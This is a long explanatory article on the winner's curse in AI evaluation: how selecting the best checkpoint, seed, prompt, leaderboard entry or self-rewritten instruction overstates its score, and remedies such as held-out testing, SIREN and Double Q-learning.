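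| What goes wrong | It pays too much, or earns less than expected | It expects too much of the winner |
| What the remedy depends on | The errors and the rivals' strategies | The errors and the spread of true values |

This difference affects how much to discount a high estimate. In the auction, an estimate of 100 should be discounted to 94 if it is the highest of 4, but to 91.8 if it is the highest of 10, because each lower estimate is further evidence that the same prize is worth less. For checkpoints from a group with a known average and spread, a given score gets the same discount however many others it beat, because the other scores measure different checkpoints.

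The two problems coincide for the ten identical copies of one model. All ten scores measure the same success rate, just as the companies' estimates measure the value of the same tract, so the best estimate of that rate is the average of the ten scores.

The optimizer's curse corresponds to the milder of Thaler's two meanings, in which the winner is merely disappointed. Thaler connects this to Harrison and March's work on postdecision surprise. He says that a university department that interviews more job candidates will hire a better one, but the new colleague is also more likely to fall short of expectations. Smith and Winkler's theorem guarantees this disappointment on average, but whether the winner also loses money depends on the price. The company in the example overestimates the tract by 6 on average when it wins, but it makes a profit of 4 because it subtracted 10 from its estimate.

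Kagel notes that economists use the term "winner's curse" inconsistently. Theorists often mean the difference between the two expected values, which is 6 in the example, even if bidders allow for it fully. Experimenters usually mean the failure to allow for it. The first sense therefore applies to every winner of a common-value auction, including careful bidders who avoid the curse in the second sense.

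The remedies also differ because bidders, unlike checkpoints, react to each other. Shrinking equally reliable scores doesn't change which checkpoint wins, but a company that lowers its bids when its rivals don't will win fewer auctions, perhaps almost none. Thaler suggests that a company that understands the curse should explain it to its rivals so that they bid less too, as the Arco engineers did by publishing their analysis. Kagel mentions a less generous interpretation, that complaining about the curse could help oil companies coordinate on lower bids.

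### What a developer can learn from auctions

Bazerman and Samuelson advise bidders to imagine that they have already won and to ask what winning would tell them. A developer can do the same before testing any checkpoints by working out an upper limit on how much the winning score will be overstated. In Bazerman and Samuelson's regression, 20% more uncertainty about a jar's value raised the winning bid by 43%, while 20% more bidders raised it by only 5%. The regression explained just 18% of the variation, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the overstatement of a winning checkpoint's score also grows more with noise than with the number of checkpoints.

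Several estimates of the same thing are more useful when pooled. In Kagel and Levin's large groups, announcing the lowest private estimate reduced the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction, although the equilibrium theory predicted an increase of $1.78. The announcement apparently led overoptimistic bidders to lower their estimates. Similarly, if two teams test the same policy on separate items, the developer should combine their scores instead of reporting the higher one.

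A fixed discount can lead people to inflate their estimates. A friend who worked as a geologist for a large oil company told Kagel that when the bidding department started to cut bids relative to the geologists' estimates, the geologists raised their estimates. They wanted to drill, and the company couldn't drill on tracts it didn't win. Similarly, if a developer subtracts five points from every team's score, teams that choose their own tests could pick ones that raise their scores.

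The strategic part of bidding has no counterpart when a developer chooses among its own policies, because the competing checkpoints or sampled responses don't pay for winning. Strategy matters again when separate developers compete and the winner has to keep a promise. Suppose four developers offer to automate a client's paperwork for a fixed price, and the cost depends mainly on how difficult the paperwork is. Each runs a small pilot and gets an unbiased estimate within $10,000 of the true cost, with errors spread evenly as before. The lowest estimate will be $6,000 too low on average, so if each developer quotes its own estimate, the winner loses $6,000 on average. The loss is smaller if some developers really can do the work more cheaply, because a low quote is then partly a sign of skill.

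The developers probably don't know how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit (2023) explain that this uncertainty matters little in standard auctions with risk-neutral bidders whose values are private and independent, but changes bidding significantly when the value is common. A developer that expects two rivals but has nine will correct too little for the winner's curse.

Rivalry can cause a similar problem without any bidding. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, with a net value of −4, and that four developers each estimate this value with an error of up to 10 in either direction. Each releases its model if its own estimate is positive, which happens 30% of the time. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the four releases its model, and a 97% chance with ten developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's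 curse. As in an auction, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, but here the mistake can harm everyone.

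## Choosing among checkpoints, seeds and submitted variants

A developer choosing among its own checkpoints or seeds usually scores them all on one selection set, called the *validation set* in machine learning, then keeps the candidate with the highest score and reports that score. De la Pena and colleagues consider some choice of this kind unavoidable in modern machine learning.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is an early machine-learning account of the resulting bias. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training data that don't carry over to new data. Developers can overfit in the same way when they choose among models, because a finite validation set also has accidents, and the top-scoring model wins partly by happening to suit them.

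### Checkpoints from one training run

In the split-half test by Chang and colleagues, the selected checkpoints lost about 96% of their lead over the run's last checkpoint when scored on unseen questions. The last checkpoint is a good baseline because a developer can keep it without any selection. The test covered 1,038 checkpoints from 75 training runs. The models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights, and the tasks were school mathematics, harder mathematics and commonsense questions. For each run, the researchers averaged the result over 200 random divisions of the test questions, using each half in turn to choose the checkpoint.

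In the median run, the best and worst checkpoint scores differ by 3.5 points, which makes selection look more promising than it is. Ten equally good checkpoints, each expected to solve 60% of the 1,319 school mathematics questions in GSM8K, would typically show a spread of 4.2 points if their errors were independent, or 2.9 points if half of the error variance were shared. A spread of 3.5 points is therefore weak evidence that some checkpoints are better than others.

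Leaving out the answer key reduced the inflation but didn't remove it. Chang and colleagues also tried a rule called *checkpoint agreement*, which picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The checkpoint it picked scored 0.28 points higher than the last checkpoint on the half used for choosing and 0.03 points lower on the other half. The rule doesn't use the correct answers, but it still adapts to the particular questions.

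To test whether choosing a checkpoint helps at all, the researchers selected checkpoints on validation examples and measured them on test questions not used in the selection. They compared the two rules above with *validation loss*, a traditional measure of how improbable the reference answers are under the model. The table gives the selected checkpoint's advantage over the last one, in percentage points, across 60 mathematics runs.

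| Selection rule | Chosen on 32 examples | Chosen on 305 to 313 examples | 95% interval for the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of generated answers | −0.31 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Checkpoint agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Validation loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

More validation data clearly improved the first two rules. Both beat validation loss by 0.7 to 0.9 points, but neither reliably beat the last checkpoint. With only 32 examples, choosing by accuracy did slightly worse on average than not choosing.

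Most of these comparisons reanalysed existing runs, so Chang and colleagues also trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with the whole procedure fixed in advance. They selected checkpoints on 1,024 questions and tested them on 4,000 others, with a similar result. Choosing by accuracy gained 0.09 points over the last checkpoint and choosing by agreement gained 0.12, and both intervals included zero.

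These results don't rule out a benefit from selection, since the interval from −0.33 to +0.35 includes a gain of a third of a point. Among the 19 mathematics configurations (combinations of model, task and training method), the average gain from choosing by accuracy was positive in 9 and negative in 10. The runs were short, between 249 and 756 training steps on small datasets. Selection could matter more in longer runs, where a model may get worse towards the end. For short runs like these, though, a developer who keeps the last checkpoint probably loses very little and avoids the overstatement.

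### Several seeds of one recipe

A developer who trains several seeds may want one good policy to ship, or may want to know whether the training recipe is any good. The second question is about what the recipe produces on average, which the best seed's score doesn't measure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for software that searches automatically for good prompts, separating the candidate that happened to look best from the performance a developer should expect on new data after rerunning the search and using whatever it returns.

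Suppose a developer trains ten seeds of a new recipe and compares the best-scoring one with a single run of the old recipe, when the two recipes are actually identical. True success rates across seeds average 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer tests each seed on a separate set of 400 items, so each measured success rate has a standard error of 2.45 points.

1. The standard deviation of the measured scores is √(1 + 6), or 2.65 points.
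2. The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the new recipe appears to be 4.1 points better.
3. Only one seventh of the variance comes from true differences, so the chosen seed is really about 0.6 points better than an average seed.

The developer who ships that seed does get the 0.6 points. But none of the 4.1 points is evidence for the new recipe, because the old recipe would have done just as well with ten attempts. A fair comparison uses the average over seeds for both recipes. An average over ten seeds is also much more precise than a single run, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing the best of ten seeds for each recipe also removes the advantage on average, provided that scores vary equally across seeds for both recipes.

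### Prompts that resemble each other

Developers also choose among prompts, the written instructions they give a model. Trying a hundred prompts costs far less than training a hundred models, so the number of candidates is often large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, measured the overstatement in the winning prompt's score on three text-classification tasks with two small language models. It varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and test items from 20 to 200. The overstatement grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of test items. On one task, with 100 prompts and 100 items, the winner's score was 8.8 percentage points too high.

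The prompts were far from independent, because most of them led the model to answer the same items correctly and so shared most of their errors. The preprint estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. This affects any correction that uses the number of candidates. With 100 items, the bound √(ln N / (2n)) gives 15.3 points for the raw count of 105 candidates and 7.9 points for an effective count of 3.5. The preprint measured an overstatement of 8.8 points with 100 prompts and 100 items, which is close to the 7.9-point bound and a little over half the 15.3-point one. Subtracting a correction more than twice the true overstatement leaves a larger error than not correcting at all. In the preprint, correcting with the raw count did worse than no correction, and correcting with the effective count did better than the raw count on every measure.

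An effective count is useful only with the formula it goes with. For 3.5 equally good candidates, the formula for the expected maximum of normal errors gives an overstatement of at most about 4.7 points on 100 items, well short of 8.8. The counts are therefore more useful as evidence that prompts are highly correlated than as numbers to put into any formula.

Prompts written by language models were the least diverse candidates. Each added the equivalent of 0.017 to 0.041 independent candidates on average, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for prompts written by hand or made by rewording others. The researchers had expected the opposite. Group size may explain part of the difference, because the average contribution tends to fall as more similar prompts join a group. Still, asking a model for another hundred prompts probably adds less real choice than it seems to, although it also adds less to the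 overstatement of the best score.

The preprint also covers how to divide a fixed number of test answers between more prompts and more items per prompt. Using nearly all of them on items worked best when accuracy on a task was already close to its maximum, but trying more prompts continued to help when there was still room to improve.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can choose among variants using its own validation set whenever it likes, but choosing by Chatbot Arena scores requires the organisers' help because the votes come from the public. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let several companies test unreleased variants under anonymous names and see the scores, without requiring them to publish every result.

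To count the variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Adding Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images raised Meta's total to 43. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, which may make other companies look less active than they were. The conference version of the paper reports that one provider, which it doesn't name, tested 27 variants and then published a single model, which ranked second.

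The researchers then simulated how much such testing could raise a score. They created a family of variants with an average Arena score of 1200, estimated each variant's score from simulated battles and kept the highest. In a second simulation, a weaker family with many submitted variants overtook a stronger family with only one. LMArena objected that the simulated boost depended almost entirely on a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

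The objection is largely fair. The paper puts the boost at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. The last column of the next table shows how widely the variants' scores would have to vary to produce each boost. It is calculated from the expected maximum of normally distributed scores.

| Source of the figure | Variants | Boost in Arena points | Standard deviation needed |
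|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, description of the simulation | 20 | about 50 | 27 |
| LMArena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | about 11 | 5 |

On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of battles, while one with an 11-point lead wins less than 52%. The simulation's boost also includes real differences between variants, so part of it comes from picking a better model, whereas LMArena's figure appears to describe only luck. Singh and colleagues also prove that the best of several scores is higher on average than a typical one, but the proof holds even if every score is perfectly accurate and the variants really differ, so it can't show how much of a winner's score is overstatement.

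The researchers' own submissions give some idea of how large the effect is in practice. Two identical copies of one model scored 17 points apart, so the better one was 8.5 points above their average. With margins of error of about 20 points, the better of two identical copies would be expected to score about 6 points above the average, so chance could easily produce this result. LMArena drew the same conclusion about the pair, whose intervals overlap. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in internal testing, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine other models between them. That 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

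LMArena defends the practice by arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence works for the part of the gain that comes from finding a better model. A company that tests 27 variants is more likely to find one that voters like, and those voters benefit when it releases that one. The defence doesn't justify publishing the winner's original score or settle whether all companies had the same opportunity. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it helped Cohere, which employs several of the paper's researchers, test nine unreleased models in 2025. Singh and colleagues asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, for example three at a time for each company.

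LMArena announced that when a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the published score would be provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the platform's policy as of April 2026, any model that began as an anonymous test has a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them.

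How well this works depends on whether the score still includes the old votes. If 3,000 votes from before the selection overstate a score by 11 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes will still leave it about 6.6 points too high. A score based only on the fresh votes would avoid this bias but be noisier at first.

Fresh votes also can't help if the tested model and the released model differ. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by the Arena organisers that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was an experimental one Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The organisers said Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the publicly available version.

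### How often the leader is really the best

Ranking models on a leaderboard also selects one as the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. It used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, and repeatedly drew new sets of test prompts. Depending on the task, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals that leaderboards often give for each model don't measure this probability.

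The paper's remedy is to report a set of models that could plausibly be the best, chosen so that it contains the true best at least 95% of the time. On six tasks, these sets contained between 8 and 35 models. The method needs only each model's result on each prompt, which a leaderboard's maintainers already have.

These figures may matter little to someone who just wants a good model, because picking the wrong one of several nearly equal models sacrifices little performance. They are more damaging to a company that advertises first place. A developer comparing its own checkpoints can also use them, by choosing the cheapest or safest from a group whose scores are too close to rank reliably.

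### Testing the winner on fresh items

The simplest way to avoid overstating the winner's score is to choose the winner on one set of items and then score it once on another. This removes the bias however many candidates there are and however correlated their errors, so the developer does not need to estimate the spread of true values or the effective number of candidates.

Testing the winner again on new questions takes very little extra computing. If 20 checkpoints have each answered 400 questions, the developer already has 8,000 answers, and another 400 from the winner adds 5%. The new questions are usually the expensive part, because somebody has to write them and check the answers.

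Suppose the developer has only 400 items, and all 20 checkpoints answer the same ones. Half of each score's error variance is shared across checkpoints, and the true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example. The developer can either use all 400 items to choose a checkpoint or hold out 200.

| | Choose on all 400, report that score | Choose on 200, report the score on the other 200 |
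|---|---|---|
| Winner's true success rate | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| Average overstatement | 2.1 points | 0 |
| Typical error of the reported score | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |

Splitting the items lowers the chosen checkpoint's true performance by about half a point, because the choice rests on less evidence. It removes the bias from the reported score but doesn't reduce the typical error (the root mean square error, which counts bias and noise together), because a 200-item test is noisy. Either score is good enough for a rough idea of performance. But a developer who compares the best of 20 checkpoints with a rival that had only one attempt should want the unbiased score, because the 2.1-point bias always favours the side with more candidates.

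More fresh items help, but precise estimates require many of them. For a policy that solves about 60% of items, a standard error of one point requires 2,400 items. If two checkpoints get different results on 10% of items, the developer needs about 16,000 items for a true difference of half a point to be twice its standard error. GSM8K's test set has only 1,319 items, so many comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints will probably remain unresolved.

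The two sets also have to be separate. The 305 mathematics validation examples that Chang and colleagues used came from only 244 original questions, because the training collection contains reworded versions of the same problem. The researchers therefore kept every version of a validation question out of training. A selection set and a final test need to be separated in the same way.

The fresh score is also no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the developer uses it to choose. If a team tests its top three checkpoints on the held-out items and keeps the best, the winner's score tends to be overstated again, though by less. A similar problem arises over many rounds if the team responds to disappointing results by training more candidates and testing them on the same items.

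### Repeated splits and SIREN

Splitting the items once into two halves wastes information, because each item is used only for choosing or only for scoring. A different random split might also produce a different winner. Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, splits the items many times and averages the results. It is meant for developers who have used an automatic tuner, a program that writes and tests many prompts within a fixed computing budget.

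1. The tuner finishes its search, and the developer freezes a shortlist of K prompts. Nobody may add to the list afterwards.
2. The developer takes a pool of benchmark items that the tuner never used and divides it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Every prompt on the shortlist gets a score S_k on the scoring half. SIREN turns the scores into weights, w_k = exp(S_k/τ) / Σ exp(S_j/τ), so that better prompts get larger weights. The number τ (tau) controls how strongly the weights favour the best prompt.
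4. The result for this division is the average of the prompts' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random divisions, ten in the experiments, and averages the results.
6. To find the uncertainty, SIREN estimates how much each benchmark item contributed to the final figure. An item can affect it directly, through the held-out scores, or indirectly, by changing the weights. The program multiplies the contributions by random numbers 2,000 times and uses the spread of the resulting totals to form a confidence interval.

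The last step, called a *bootstrap*, makes the method practical because the developer doesn't have to run the tuner again. Each item gets the same random number for every model and budget, so comparisons between models account for their having answered the same questions.

Step 3 weights the prompts instead of choosing the best one outright because a tiny change in scores can switch the winner between two nearly equal prompts, which invalidates the mathematics behind the interval. In a controlled test, intervals meant to contain the target 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time with outright choice, but 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with weights.

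However, Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1 and measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. Suppose three prompts score 40%, 35% and 30% on the scoring half. Their weights are 35.0%, 33.3% and 31.7%. If they then score 38%, 36% and 31% on the held-out half, SIREN's estimate is 35.1%, almost the same as their plain average of 35.0%. This is the expected accuracy for a developer who picks a prompt from the shortlist nearly at random, whereas most developers would use the top-scoring one.

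In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 openly available models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They used two tuners, random search and a prompt-optimization system called DSPy, at four computing budgets, for 176 combinations in all. They compared SIREN with reporting the highest score, with using one held-out split, and with using ten held-out splits and choosing an outright winner on each. The table shows how far each method's figure was above or below a common reference on average, in percentage points. The last row counts how often each method matched the reference on whether the tuned prompts beat the default one.

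| | Highest score | One held-out split | Ten held-out splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Agreement, out of 176 | 109 | 121 | 135 | 167 |

SIREN looks far better than the alternatives here, but the comparison favors it because the reference comes from applying SIREN's own weighting rule to 100,000 random divisions of the same scores. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the best prompt's value will differ from this reference. Luck in selection can't inflate the figures for ten held-out splits, yet the one in the first row is more than two points above the reference, presumably because the selected prompts are better than the shortlist's average. In every row, the highest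 score is 0.7 to 0.9 points above the ten-split figure. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much the highest score is inflated, since part of it comes from choosing on half of the questions, which finds slightly worse prompts.

The difference can change a decision. With its default prompt, the model Yi-1.5 solved 19.6% of the mathematics questions. With a tuning budget of 1.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the best tuned prompt scored 21.4%, and the reference was 19.3%. The selected prompts scored 21.1% across ten held-out splits, so a developer who used the best prompt would probably have gained from tuning. Judged by the reference, however, tuning made the model slightly worse and the highest score was misleading.

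Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and also score each method against its own target on fresh data. The highest score differed from the winner's value by 0.22 points on average, and SIREN's estimate differed from the value of its weighted mixture by 0.24. Both methods led to the right conclusion about tuning in 165 of the 176 cases. They were about equally accurate in this experiment, so the choice between them depends mainly on whether a developer intends to use the winner or the mixture.

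SIREN's formal guarantee is also narrow. It is a large-sample result that assumes the number of benchmark items grows while the numbers of models, budgets, prompts and divisions stay fixed. It requires a smooth weighting rule, so it covers choosing the top prompt outright only under extra conditions. In the law experiments, SIREN's figure differed by 0.66 points from a separate test of the same weighting rule. The guarantee also takes the finished search and its shortlist as given, so it doesn't cover what a second run of the tuner would find, or a search in which the developer keeps adding candidates after seeing the results.

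## Repeated selection on the same evaluation

A developer who selects a policy once overstates one score, but many systems involve repeated selection. The developer starts each round from the last winner and scores the new candidates on the same items, so the luck in one winning score carries over into later rounds. An early version of this problem arose in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns the value of its actions partly from its own earlier estimates.

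### Q-learning and its maximum

In Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, the agent keeps an estimate Q for every action in every situation, or *state*. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, reaches a new state and moves its estimate towards

r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions in the new state)

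The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent doesn't know the true values of the next actions, so it uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which introduces a small optimizer's curse at every learning step.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this overestimate for an agent whose estimates are inexact because it stores them in a neural network. They assumed that each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε. If n actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, the same expression as for the winning bidder in an auction with uniform errors. With five actions and errors of up to 0.3, c is 0.2.

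The update then passes this excess back to the previous state, where taking the maximum adds more. Suppose γ is 0.95 and every state has five equally good actions with fresh errors, so each maximum adds 0.2. The last state before the end passes back 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. The state before that passes back 0.95 × (0.2 + 0.19), or 0.37. Ten steps back the excess is about 1.5, and over a very long chain it approaches 3.8, 19 times the excess from a single maximum.

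This can ruin the agent's choices as well as its estimates. States nearer a goal should have higher values, but discounting makes only a small difference between neighbouring states. If the excess is larger than that difference, the agent can no longer tell which way leads to the goal. In the worst case Thrun and Schwartz analysed, learning should fail when γ is above 1/(1 + c), or 0.83 in the example. Their simulated robot had to find a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and even with the most successful type of approximation it learned nothing useful once γ reached 0.98. With a less successful type, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

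In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) linked the effect to the winner's curse and to Smith and Winkler's paper. His example was simulated roulette, where a player can place a $1 bet in 170 ways or walk away, which pays nothing. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better schedule for the size of the updates, it still valued every bet above $9.

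### Choosing with one set of estimates and scoring with another

Van Hasselt's solution separates the choice from the score. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and observes the reward and the new state.
2. It picks one table at random to update, say A.
3. It uses A to find the best action in the new state.
4. It looks up the value of that action in B, and uses that value to update A.

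When the random choice is B, the tables swap roles, so each table works like a selection set for some updates and like a held-out set for others. Each experience updates only one table, so luck that makes an action look good in A does not carry over to B.

The value from B is an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's worth, but on average it underestimates the best action's worth, because A sometimes picks the wrong action. The shortfall equals the expected regret, so it disappears when all the actions are equally good. Van Hasselt proved that the method still reaches the best policy in the long run if the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action often enough.

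In the roulette test, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning did. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, it also found clearly better policies, although its value estimates were about as inaccurate as Q-learning's. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning and able to persist throughout training.

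### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Self-improving language models have a similar structure, with a written instruction in place of the table of values. Hu and Tang studied a loop in which a model repeatedly edits its own instruction:

1. The model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
2. The program scores each version on a selection set of n items.
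3. If the best version beats the current instruction, it becomes the current instruction. Otherwise nothing changes.
4. The next round uses the same n items, and the loop runs for 20 rounds.

This rule is called *greedy acceptance*. Hu and Tang also kept 600 held-out items per task that the loop never used to make choices. The main experiments used two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question."

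After some exploratory runs, Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in writing before launching 336 new runs. The next table shows the final results for greedy acceptance, averaged over eight runs per cell. The gain is the improvement over the starting sentence on held-out items, and the gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 256 items | Gap, 16 items | Gap, 256 items |
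|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points with 256 items. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Larger selection sets also produced better instructions on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

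The overstatement grew over the rounds, but at a slowing rate. With 16 items, the current instruction's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 points in the next seven and 13.6 points in the rest, after allowing for the starting sentence's own luck. A simple case shows why the growth slows. Suppose every version truly solves 60% of items, the test has 100 items and the errors are independent. Because the items never change, keeping the best version after every round gives the same result as taking the best of all the versions at the end. After one round the loop has scored five versions, and the best score is 5.7 points too high on average. After 20 rounds it has scored 81, and the best score is 11.9 points too high, only about twice as much.

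### Why harmful proposals make accepted gains less believable

In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every proposal on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. Larger models' rewrites were not much better.

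A loop that mostly sees harmful proposals will mostly accept lucky ones. Take a single proposal per round, and suppose the measured difference between it and the current instruction has a standard error of 4 points. How often the loop accepts the proposal, and how wrong the measured gain then is, depends on the true effect:

| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average measured gain if accepted | Average overstatement if accepted |
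|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points better | 84% | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| No difference | 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 points worse | 16% | 2.1 | 6.1 |

The measured difference is unbiased for every proposal in the table. The bias comes entirely from looking only at accepted proposals. A proposal that is 4 points worse can pass only if its measurement error is above +4, so any such proposal that is accepted has a large positive error.

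If every proposal is 4 points worse than the current policy and the loop draws new items each time, accuracy falls by about 0.6 points per round on average. After 20 rounds, accuracy has fallen by about 13 points, but the logged gain is nearly 7. This is regressional Goodhart, a loss in the true goal from selecting on a noisy measure.

Hu and Tang tested this reasoning on changes that real loops accepted in the first round, when no earlier choice had used the selection items. They predicted the overstatement from the noise in the scores and the spread of true effects in a separate pilot. With 16 items, they predicted 6.0 points if they ignored the acceptance step and 9.0 if they included it, and the observed average was 9.1. With 64 items, the prediction including acceptance was 3.8 points and the observed average was 3.2. The agreement holds only on average. On Banking77 with 16 items, the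 prediction was 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was 12.9, though the observed figure comes from only four accepted changes.

### How a lucky winner can block later improvements

In later rounds, the overstatement was smaller than predicted for fresh items. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected instruction overstated their gain by 5.2 points instead of the predicted 9.7. With 64 items, they overstated it by 1.9 points instead of 3.7.

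The likely reason is that the current instruction's score is already inflated by luck. In the example with 81 equally good versions, the winner truly solves 60% of items but scores about 72% on the selection set. Suppose the next proposal truly solves 65%. It has to score above 72% to replace the current instruction, which will happen only about 7% of the time. If the loop tested both on new items, the better one would come out ahead roughly three times in four. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism *lock-in*. Lock-in also blocks harmful proposals, because they too need more luck to get through.

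The evidence for lock-in is indirect. In the exploratory runs, 61% of first-round proposals beat the current instruction on the selection set, but only 1.7% did in rounds 11 to 20. The share that was better on held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%, so the loops seem to have rejected some real improvements. But almost all of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is about the precision of the held-out test, so they may not have been improvements at all. Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism causally, and later proposals might also share some of the current instruction's luck, which would weaken the effect.

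Lock-in could even help on balance. In one exploratory setting, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set of 64 items for every round. These loops accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused their items, but gained 14.4 points compared with 21.3. The comparison rests on three runs of each kind, though it fits the arithmetic above, because blocking nearly all proposals sacrifices little improvement when most of them are harmful.

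### Better starting points and two prompt optimizers

A loop that starts from one bare sentence can find easy gains, so Hu and Tang also ran a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that one of the model's earlier runs had produced. They also tested two widely available prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA uses a language model to reflect on an instruction's failures and improve it. It scores candidates on the same validation set throughout the run and returns the highest scorer. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them. The table compares gains on the selection items and on the 600 held-out items, in percentage points. GEPA's figures are from runs with a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

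| | Selection gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Selection gain, 256 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from a competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop from a competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
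| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In every row, the apparent gain on 16 items was much larger than the gain on the held-out test. Running GEPA longer widened the gap. After 2,250 scored answers on TREC, the gain was 45.0 points on the 16 items and 18.5 points on the held-out test. These results don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, because its developers measured those on separate test sets.

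A larger validation set did not help GEPA find better instructions, probably because scoring it used up the budget. With a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA could reflect on its failures about 40 times with 16 validation items, but only three to five times with 256. MIPROv2 gives a cleaner comparison because it searched almost the same instructions with both set sizes. The larger set doubled its held-out gain on TREC but required sixteen times as much scoring. In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 returned the starting instruction.

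The loop figures from a competent start need some caution because Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs in each cell after seeing the results of the first four. They call the combined significance tests exploratory.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

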